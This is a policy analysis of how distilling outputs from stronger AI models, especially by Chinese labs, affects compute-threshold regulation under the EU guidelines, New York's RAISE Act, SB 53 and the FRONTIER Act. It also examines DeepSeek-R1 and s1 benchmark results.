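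Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, suggests in Interconnected that the United States might keep a competitor behind by letting some distillation continue. Xu reasons that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, although resourceful engineers can eventually overtake the people they learned from. Xu's claim about models is too strong. In February 2026 Lambert pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributed much of this to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. Filtering and reinforcement learning can also make a student more capable than its teacher.

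### The case that a firm's own training decides how close it gets

Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, and Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, think officials have overestimated distillation. Both use it in their own work. Their argument can also be set out as premises:

1. A stronger model's text helps most during fine-tuning, when the student first learns how to approach a kind of task.
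2. The largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts.
3. Reinforcement learning requires a firm's own chips, tasks, scoring programs and engineers.
4. A firm that lost its teacher could get starting examples in other ways.

Conclusion: distillation makes a capable developer faster, but it cannot by itself bring a firm near the frontier.

In June 2026, Millidge described distilled text as data for a "cold start". Reinforcement learning can't begin until the model sometimes succeeds. In DeepSeek's method, the model answers each question 16 times and learns nothing from it if all 16 answers fail. If a base model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all 16 answers will fail. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to 10%, that chance falls to 19%. These success rates are invented, but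 they show why a teacher makes the start much more efficient.

A firm can also manage without a teacher, because the weaker model still succeeds in about one group in seven. Its developer can save the correct answers, fine-tune the model on them and repeat the process. Millidge writes that this works but uses more compute, and gives R1-Zero as proof that a model can learn to reason without a teacher's examples. Microsoft has made a similar claim for a recent model, but Millidge is somewhat sceptical because reasoning traces are now all over the internet and would be hard to remove completely from training text.

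Western companies also buy data that serves the same purpose. Firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge says Western laboratories "distill from humans", while Chinese ones distil from Western laboratories and from each other. China has plenty of experts who could do this work, but Millidge suspects that Chinese firms use models instead because models are vastly cheaper and give much of the same quality.

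Xu is less confident about the supply of experts. China has no fully developed industry selling expert data to AI laboratories, and a research team Xu met had tried Chinese vendors and found their work poor. Xu expects such an industry to appear if laboratories need it, because the business has low barriers to entry. Xu therefore thinks losing access to American models would be a temporary setback. By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing of new data companies in China and of laboratories that wanted to buy from them.

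The comparison with human experts is a good reply to the charge that Chinese firms do something Western firms do not, though it does not address how the Chinese firms get access. It is weaker as evidence that distillation matters little. If expert data costs American companies billions of dollars, a cheap substitute is a large advantage to a firm without that money. A count based on training compute includes neither the cost of expert data nor the savings from distillation, which are mostly in money and data.

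Lambert's point that the strongest model is often not the best teacher is harder for the agencies to answer. If a student mainly copied its teacher's ability, the strongest model should teach best. According to Lambert and Brand, a leading open set of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old model by the standards of 2026. Lambert does not know whether Olmo would improve even with free access to the reasoning traces of Claude or Gemini. One possible explanation is that a new teacher's examples only help if the developer also redoes an earlier stage of the student's training. Chinese laboratories may have solved this problem without publishing how, so the failures of open projects don't prove that closed ones fail too.

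Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation were enough, everyone would easily catch up with the best open-weight models by training on their outputs. Many firms have tried something similar. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones. He also reports that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when lawyers asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. The argument shows that distillation alone is not enough, but the agencies' case requires only that firms with some chips and skilled engineers get much closer with it than without it.

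Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in July 2026 that reinforcement learning makes distillation more important, because a strong model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert replied that a large run may involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Grading them all with a frontier model would cost $10–20 million, at an assumed price of 50 cents each. Some companies could afford that, but Lambert adds that the strongest models are slow, which would slow down training, and that they may grade no better than a smaller model built for the purpose.

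A teacher can also help reinforcement learning by writing the tasks, which takes less work than grading because a task is written only once, while every attempt at it has to be graded. Anthropic says that distillers sometimes want tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, as well as answers to imitate. Millidge calls the variety and robustness of tasks a real bottleneck. If a stronger model can supply those tasks, distillation helps with reinforcement learning, the stage where Lambert and Millidge say it matters least. The model may not supply good ones, since tasks have to be hard for current models and must not reward cheating.

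Even on Lambert and Millidge's argument, a count of very large training runs will miss Chinese firms if they come close to the frontier through better engineering rather than distillation. Lambert and Brand also think Chinese laboratories have much more compute than they did a year earlier, some of it in places such as Malaysia, and need less of it to serve customers. If so, a count could also be too low because outsiders have underestimated how much compute these firms have.

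### Anthropic's two claims about chips

Anthropic agrees with the agencies that distillation matters a great deal. It writes that rapid Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and that extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips". Anthropic supports export controls, and it uses these claims to argue that Chinese progress is not evidence that the controls have failed and that stricter limits on chips would also limit distillation.

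The claims are compatible if distillation multiplies the value of a firm's own compute, though they seem to conflict because restricting chips should matter less if outputs replace them. Suppose a strong teacher makes each unit of training compute as useful as five units without one. A firm with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then match one that used 10^25 without a teacher. A firm with 2 × 10^22 FLOP would reach only the level of 10^23, still far behind. The factor of five is invented, and the real factor is unlikely to be the same at every scale, but the general pattern fits the lower scores of DeepSeek's smaller student models.

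Anthropic's claim about chips is doubtful if it refers to extraction itself. Claude runs on chips belonging to Anthropic or a cloud provider, so a firm that collects Claude's answers needs accounts and money, but few chips of its own. Fine-tuning doesn't require many either. Training a base model and reinforcement learning do require advanced chips, so the claim is more plausible if it means that a firm needs chips to make full use of the outputs.

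A shortage of chips may encourage distillation. Lambert describes access to a commercial model as a way for a firm that has money but cannot buy enough chips to get more compute. Getting around a ban on using such a model is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. Export controls could thus increase demand for the outputs of American models while limiting what firms can do with them. Lambert still expects restrictions on chip sales to have far more effect than restrictions on distillation. An article in Lawfare treats the two kinds of restriction as complementary.

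Recent reports suggest that distillation and compute both matter. In November 2026 a person familiar with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) told Reuters that better defences against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. New US limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres could delay it further. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Business Times article carrying the story, adds that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and a delay does not show how good the model would have been without distillation. In the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters, which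 is the kind of engineering gain that Lambert and Millidge emphasise.

A compute threshold is too high for firms with a strong teacher model if Anthropic is right about extraction, but some lower threshold still applies to them if it is right about chips. The invented factor of five would lower the EU's threshold for these firms from 10^25 FLOP to 2 × 10^24. That would include DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, but probably not a start-up with a paid account and a few hundred chips.

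### Four points that divide the two sides

Everyone quoted here accepts that distillation helps and that the leading Chinese laboratories also do good work of their own. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far distillation lets firms catch up.

One dispute is over how much training compute developers save by training on a stronger model's outputs. The agencies' argument depends on distillation greatly reducing the total compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Millidge expects distillation to save compute mostly in early post-training and to have little effect on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lambert thinks the saving is shrinking because fine-tuning now contributes less to a model's final performance than it once did.

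The two sides also disagree about what the accused firms took and whether it improved their models. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data but got little from it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the agencies' allegations altogether.

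Writers also disagree about whether providers can cut off distillers' access to their models. Wildeford and Bearman recommend sanctions on distillers and identity checks on customers, which make sense only if access can be restricted. Thompson, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, considers distillation nearly impossible to stop. A firm may also be able to switch to distilling from another provider's models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, describes Moonshot doing so as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Millidge and Xu doubt that a complete cut-off would do lasting damage.

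How many more organisations distillation could bring near the frontier depends on how much compute and expertise it requires. Most of the argument so far has been about companies that already have substantial compute and experienced staff. Xu thinks the independent laboratories among them rely on distillation more than laboratories inside large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. If distillation only works for firms with thousands of chips and a skilled team, it adds a limited number of firms that could release near-frontier models, many of them already well known. But a compute-based count could miss most of the organisations that matter if distillation also works for much smaller firms.

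## Changing the count to include the stronger model's compute

A third view is that distillation does bring some firms closer to the frontier than their own compute would suggest, but that training compute can still be the measure. A student model's ability comes partly from the compute used to train its teacher. If regulators and forecasters added that compute to the student's own, a compute-based count might include the organisations it now misses.

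Suppose a firm has a base model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about the same as DeepSeek-V3. It fine-tunes this model on 5 billion tokens of text from another company's closed model, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the student uses 40 billion parameters on each token and the teacher uses 200 billion, fine-tuning takes 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP and generating the text takes 2 × 10^21. With both included, the student's total is still about 3 × 10^24. Adding all of the teacher's training compute would raise it to 3.03 × 10^26, about a hundred times as much.

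### Two proposals for adjusting the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat distillation as one of several techniques that could let developers avoid regulation by staying under a compute threshold. They propose regulating any model distilled from a teacher above the threshold, however little compute went into training the student. They also propose lowering the threshold for distilled models by the amount of compute that distillation saves, which they put at up to about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would give thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

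The first proposal covers the example model in both places, because its teacher is above both thresholds. The second covers it only in the EU, since 3 × 10^24 is more than 10^24 but less than 10^25. However, the second proposal requires less information, because a regulator would need to know only that the developer used distillation, not how much compute it took to train the teacher.

Lowering the threshold would not have overwhelmed regulators when Pistillo and Villalobos were writing. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the number of such organisations could grow quickly because distillation takes few resources. A team of six developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on outputs from GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

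Their evidence for a tenfold saving is thin. They report that Orca took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and that another student, TinyBERT, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. But a student that is ten times smaller gives a tenfold saving only if it performs as well as its teacher, and these ratios do not establish that. Their one comparison at equal performance shows the best distilled models matching ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. With that factor, the EU threshold would fall only to 4 × 10^24, and the example model would remain below it.

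Pistillo and Villalobos separately propose counting fine-tuning in general only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They calculate from a published scaling law that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2%, which they take as the smallest reliable improvement. In the example, fine-tuning takes only 0.04% of the base model's compute, so this rule would exclude it. But the scaling law describes training on ordinary text, and an operation spent training on a frontier model's worked solutions may improve a model far more, so distillation needs its own rule.

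### What the European Commission counts

The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For distillation, the Commission distinguishes the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs from the compute used to train the teacher.

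The compute used to generate the teacher's outputs counts if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes outputs that the developer discards, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The Commission lets developers leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation," which covers the teacher's own training.

The guidelines do not count the original model's compute toward a distilled model, although they have a similar rule for weights. A developer who starts from an existing model's weights, or merges several models' weights, must include the compute that trained them. The student's count in the example therefore includes the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train its base model, but not the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher, because the firm never had the teacher's weights.

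The Commission does not discuss student models trained on another company's closed model. Its rule on synthetic data makes no exception for data generated on someone else's chips, so on a literal reading the student's developer must add the compute used to generate the answers it bought. That compute would be hard to estimate to within 30%, the accuracy the Commission expects, because a customer of a closed model does not know how many parameters it uses.

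The answer makes little practical difference because the amount is so small. The student's total under the guidelines is 3.003 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach 10^25, the firm would have to generate and train on about 11 trillion tokens of the teacher's text, more than two thousand times as many as in the example.

Under a further rule, a firm that modifies another developer's model normally takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm in the example had downloaded its base model, its fine-tuning would have used about 1/800 of the compute needed to meet that threshold. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indicator of that. This indicator could easily fail for distillation, which may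 change a model's capabilities a great deal with little compute.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the Commission's summary, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

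### New York's distillation clause

New York came close to adopting the first of the two proposals. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also included any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The journalist Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the distillation provision was meant to ensure the law still applied to companies such as DeepSeek.

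The clause was much narrower than its purpose suggests. It covered only supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". It arguably excluded students that gained only part of their teacher's ability, and students that learned by reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader. The teacher also had to be a frontier model in the first sense, so if one firm distilled a frontier model and a second firm distilled the result, the clause did not cover the second firm's model.

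It is unclear whether the example model would have qualified. The Act defined compute cost as the cost of the "final training run" at average US cloud prices. Based on DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $5.1 million, just over the limit. If the final training run includes only the fine-tuning, it would cost about $2,000.

The Act's duties also fell only on large developers, those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A firm whose distilled models each cost as much as DeepSeek-V3 would have had to train about eighteen of them to reach that sum. So the clause would have applied mainly to rich companies distilling their own or other firms' models. DeepSeek may have spent enough in total to qualify, but the training cost it published for V3 is far below the threshold.

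Hochul had signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the earlier text, dropping the distillation clause. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, without mentioning distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) both confirm that the clause was removed. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

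The reasons given for the rewrite were general. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the amendments addressed this by aligning the Act with California's SB 53. Hochul had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). The distillation clause therefore probably disappeared because California had no equivalent, not because anyone had decided that distilled models posed little risk. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that the governor's draft had "let China off the hook".

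### One student model under each rule

Cooley says New York's new definition matches the one in SB 53 nearly word for word. Developers count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of an existing model. The total includes the base model's compute but not the teacher's, because collecting a model's text does not modify that model.

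Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses the same test. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) has no distillation clause in its definition of a frontier model. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. That makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary models will outgrow a fixed threshold. If distillation made models below 10^26 FLOP dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to include them.

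| Rule | Figure that matters | Result for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Add all of the teacher's training compute | 3.03 × 10^26 FLOP | Above the EU and US thresholds |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, first proposal | The teacher's 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered in the EU and the US |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, second proposal | 3 × 10^24 FLOP, against 10^24 (EU) or 10^25 (US) | Covered in the EU only |
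| EU guidelines | 3.003 × 10^24 FLOP, against 10^25 | Below the threshold, but the Commission could designate it |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | About $5.1 million or $2,000, against $5 million | Unclear, with duties only for developers that had spent over $100 million |
| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 53 | 3.001 × 10^24 FLOP, against 10^26 | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act bill | 3.001 × 10^24 FLOP, against 10^26 | Not covered |

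Even if the example model had been trained without a teacher, it would be far below the American thresholds. A forecaster who copied any of these legal definitions, except New York's abandoned one, would therefore count the firm as if it had never used distillation.

### Problems with charging a student for its teacher

Outsiders often do not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, and a firm that breaks a provider's terms of use to collect outputs has a strong reason to hide which models it used. The European Commission has a fallback for a similar problem. If a firm modifies a model posing systemic risk and can neither find out nor estimate the original's training compute, its limit is a third of the legal threshold instead of a third of the original's training compute. A distillation rule could likewise treat every leading closed model as above the threshold. Regulators would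 then not need to know the teacher's compute, but they would still have to detect the distillation.

A harder problem is deciding how much of the teacher's compute to count. Counting all of it treats a student that learned from a thousand answers the same as one that learned from a billion, and implies that both are as good as the teacher. One alternative is to divide the teacher's training compute evenly among all the tokens it ever generates. If the teacher in the example generated 10^15 tokens over its lifetime (an invented figure), the 5 billion that the firm collected would account for 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is negligible. The two methods differ by a factor of 200,000, and neither measures how much the student learned.

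Counting all of the stronger model's compute toward the student's total would also bring far too many developers into the count. Pistillo and Villalobos note that by the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. A hobbyist who fine-tuned one of these on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would count as a frontier developer. New York's $5 million minimum was a sensible attempt to avoid this, although the wording left it unclear which costs to include. Any workable rule needs a minimum for the student's own training compute, which makes it similar to lowering the threshold for firms with a strong teacher.

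Many students have more than one teacher, and NVIDIA used more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Adding up the teachers' compute would count the same training several times if they came from one base model, as they often do. Counting only the largest teacher avoids this, but gives no extra weight to a student that combined skills from several unrelated models. Some teachers may also be students themselves, so a rule has to set how far back to count. New York stopped after one step, which is simple but lets developers get around the rule by distilling through an intermediate model.

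Ordinary web text now also contains model outputs. The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. If a rule counted the stronger model's training compute and covered such text, almost every new model's total would include compute from earlier frontier models. Excluding the text would let a firm train on a dataset of a closed model's answers without counting any of that model's compute, once anyone had published the dataset. This exception matters little under the EU's present rule because the excluded compute is so small, but it would matter a great deal under a rule that also counted the stronger model's training compute.

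### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

The AI researcher Sara Hooker objects to compute thresholds on broader grounds. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in which she points out that many techniques "dramatically improve performance" without adding to training FLOP. Thresholds don't account for any of these techniques, so if she is right, correcting the count for distillation would fix only one of many omissions.

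The other techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos discuss support her point. Adding parameters to a trained model can save 20–76% of the compute needed to train a larger one. A model can also do more calculation for each request, and they estimate that increasing this a hundredfold to a thousandfold can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They propose a separate correction for each technique. For a developer that used both distillation and added parameters, the American threshold would fall from 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the largest savings multiplied, though nobody knows whether they do. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom they also quote, adds that a fixed threshold encourages developers to stay just below it without making their models safer.

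Defenders of thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, reply that compute is only meant to be a first filter. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise describe thresholds as a way of "pre-selecting" models for closer attention. A crude filter is acceptable if better tests follow. In the EU, for example, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models and so should not face the extra duties.

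The first-filter reply is a good one when the filter lets in too many models, because later tests can clear the harmless ones. It is much weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, because nobody then has to test it, and distillation is likely to produce such models. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold helps only if somebody notices the model. The reply does even less for a compute-based count of potential releasers. Forecasters who count models above a threshold do not test the ones below it, so the total leaves out whatever the filter misses.

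### Tests based on capability or revenue

A capability test would measure how well a model performs, regardless of how much compute or borrowed output went into it. California considered a similar test in 2024. A draft of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The draft would have covered the example model if it had learned enough from its teacher, without anyone having to identify the teacher. The final version of the bill, which the governor vetoed, went back to compute and cost.

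Capability tests also have weaknesses. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much compute it will use, but can only predict how the model will score on a benchmark. Scores can also be misleadingly high if the student model trained on examples resembling the test. A rule based on these tests also needs a capability threshold. The EU's definition refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so a student model slightly behind them might not meet it, even though its published weights could still be dangerous.

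A revenue test does not measure capability. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act place their heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Lapowsky points out that this leaves out developers that have built powerful models but do not yet earn much. The FRONTIER Act bill sets a lower revenue threshold of $50 million over three years but also requires at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, so it would not cover a firm that used distillation to avoid spending that much.

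Revenue tests reasonably spare small companies the cost of compliance, but they are a poor guide to which companies could release a near-frontier model, because a firm that gives its weights away may earn little from them. New York also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so an AI laboratory inside a large technology group would easily pass the $500 million threshold, while an independent one might not. If Xu is right that independent Chinese laboratories rely more on distillation, a revenue test is most likely to miss the firms that a compute threshold already misses.

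A compute-based count should be based on what Pistillo and Villalobos, borrowing a term from Epoch AI, call "adjusted compute", the amount of compute it would take to train a model to the same level of performance without help from earlier models. To work this out for an existing model, someone has to measure its performance first, and could then use that measurement directly. Forecasters can't measure models that don't exist yet, so they have to assume how much compute a teacher saves. The difference between a factor of 2.5 and a factor of ten is enough to determine whether a firm like the one in the example counts.

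## How much training compute a stronger model's outputs save

Early experiments suggested that a student model picks up a teacher's style more easily than its ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mainly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Paid raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. They had learned ChatGPT's style; when ChatGPT answered with a list, for example, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81% of the time. The researchers concluded that open developers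 would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

Imitation worked better when the aim was narrow. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad mix of conversations instead lowered the model's score from 20 to 15. So in 2023 a developer could already use imitation to gain a narrow skill with little compute, but not general ability.

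Reasoning traces later gave student models more to learn from than ordinary chat answers did, but base models improved in the same period, so the better results of 2025 may be due as much to the base models as to the traces. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, but Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone.

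### The scores of DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek fine-tuned its six student models on about 800,000 examples and gave them no reinforcement learning, so their scores show the effect of training on a teacher's text alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. AIME has 30 problems from an American high school mathematics competition, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions at PhD level. The first row is an ordinary Qwen model, not trained on R1's traces, that *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used for comparison.

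| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32 billion | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| R1 student on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1 student on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1 student on Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1 student on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 student on Llama | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
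| R1 student on Llama | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

These scores allow a rough estimate of the compute saved. The smallest student matches the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on both mathematics tests. If Alibaba trained the two base models on the same number of tokens, the student needed about a twentieth of the compute. On GPQA the smallest student is far behind. Only the 7-billion-parameter student matches the ordinary model there, so the estimate rises to between a fifth and a quarter of the compute. GPQA depends more on scientific knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

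The saving in mathematics is probably smaller than it looks. DeepSeek built its two smallest students on Qwen2.5-Math, a version that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so some of their skill came from the base model. The students also write long answers. On a set of 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote 8,793 tokens per problem on average and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. A student that learns to work like R1 needs less training compute to reach a given score, but it uses more compute on every question. Still, extra tokens alone do not explain the gap between R1 and GPT-4o. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

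None of the students is an example of a model catching up with one trained on much more compute. The 32-billion-parameter student used nearly as much training compute as its teacher, R1 (about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including its base model, compared with less than 4 × 10^24), and still scored lower on all three tests. A firm that distils a closed frontier model may be learning from a model trained with ten or a hundred times its own compute, and DeepSeek's experiment did not test a gap of that size.

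### Learning to reason without a teacher

DeepSeek also tried to get the same result without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and science. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million attempts. The last column of the table gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

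| Training added to the 32B base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's text only | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still fall short of distilled ones. The computing power is enormous compared with fine-tuning, but not compared with training the base model. Even if every attempt had run to the limit of 32,768 tokens, generating the attempts and training on them would have taken roughly 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1.2% of the base model's training compute. Both models in the table therefore have almost the same total training compute. The experiment shows that training on a teacher's text can produce a much more capable model with the same compute. It doesn't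 show how much more compute the model without a teacher would have needed to catch up, because DeepSeek compared only one such run.

A larger base model did much better without a teacher. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, scored 77.9% on AIME, higher than any of the distilled students. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's training rewarded only correct final answers and the required format. It took 101,000 GPU-hours, or at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 11% of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. So a firm that already has a base model as good as V3 could save at most about a tenth of its total training compute by using a teacher for this stage. It would also save time and avoid failed experiments, which may matter more than the compute.

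DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME and 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 79.2% and 75.7% it gives for OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model. R1-Zero was well behind o1 in programming contests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and offers a guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1, which it calls speculative. If that guess is roughly right, DeepSeek matched o1 on these two tests with about a tenth of the compute and without training on o1's reasoning traces. It had the advantage of knowing that such a model was possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know that the effort is worth making.

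R1-Zero may have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek reports that V3's training text included web pages with a significant number of answers written by those models, and that V3 may have acquired knowledge from them. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. To check whether a model could learn to reason without having seen any traces, it repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. On the 2025 competition, held after the base model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This is good evidence that a model can learn some reasoning without traces, but its 2024 score was far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

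Examples still made training faster. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same V3 base model, starting with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. After this step alone, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, whereas R1-Zero had started at 15.6%. A few thousand examples therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero got from 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised R1's score to 74.0%. R1-Zero's reasoning had also been hard to read and had switched between English and Chinese, and the examples helped reduce these problems.

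### How many examples a student needs

A student model can learn a good deal from far fewer than 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected a reasoning trace for each from a Gemini model that showed its reasoning at the time. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could answer. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 examples, covering 50 subjects and favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about seven GPU-hours, or less than 0.001% of the base model's training compute.

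Muennighoff and colleagues compared their student, s1, with other models of the same size:

| Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 (s1) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| 17,000 (Sky-T1) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| 17,000 (Bespoke-32B) | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| 800,000 (DeepSeek's student) | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

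Training on 1,000 examples raised s1's AIME score by 23 points, and DeepSeek's student, trained on 799,000 more, scored another 23 points higher. The projects used different teachers and methods, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly the benefit of more examples declines. The test also has only 30 problems, so s1's gain amounts to seven more correct answers. Lengthening s1's reasoning, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, raised its score to 56.7%, close to its teacher's 60.0%.

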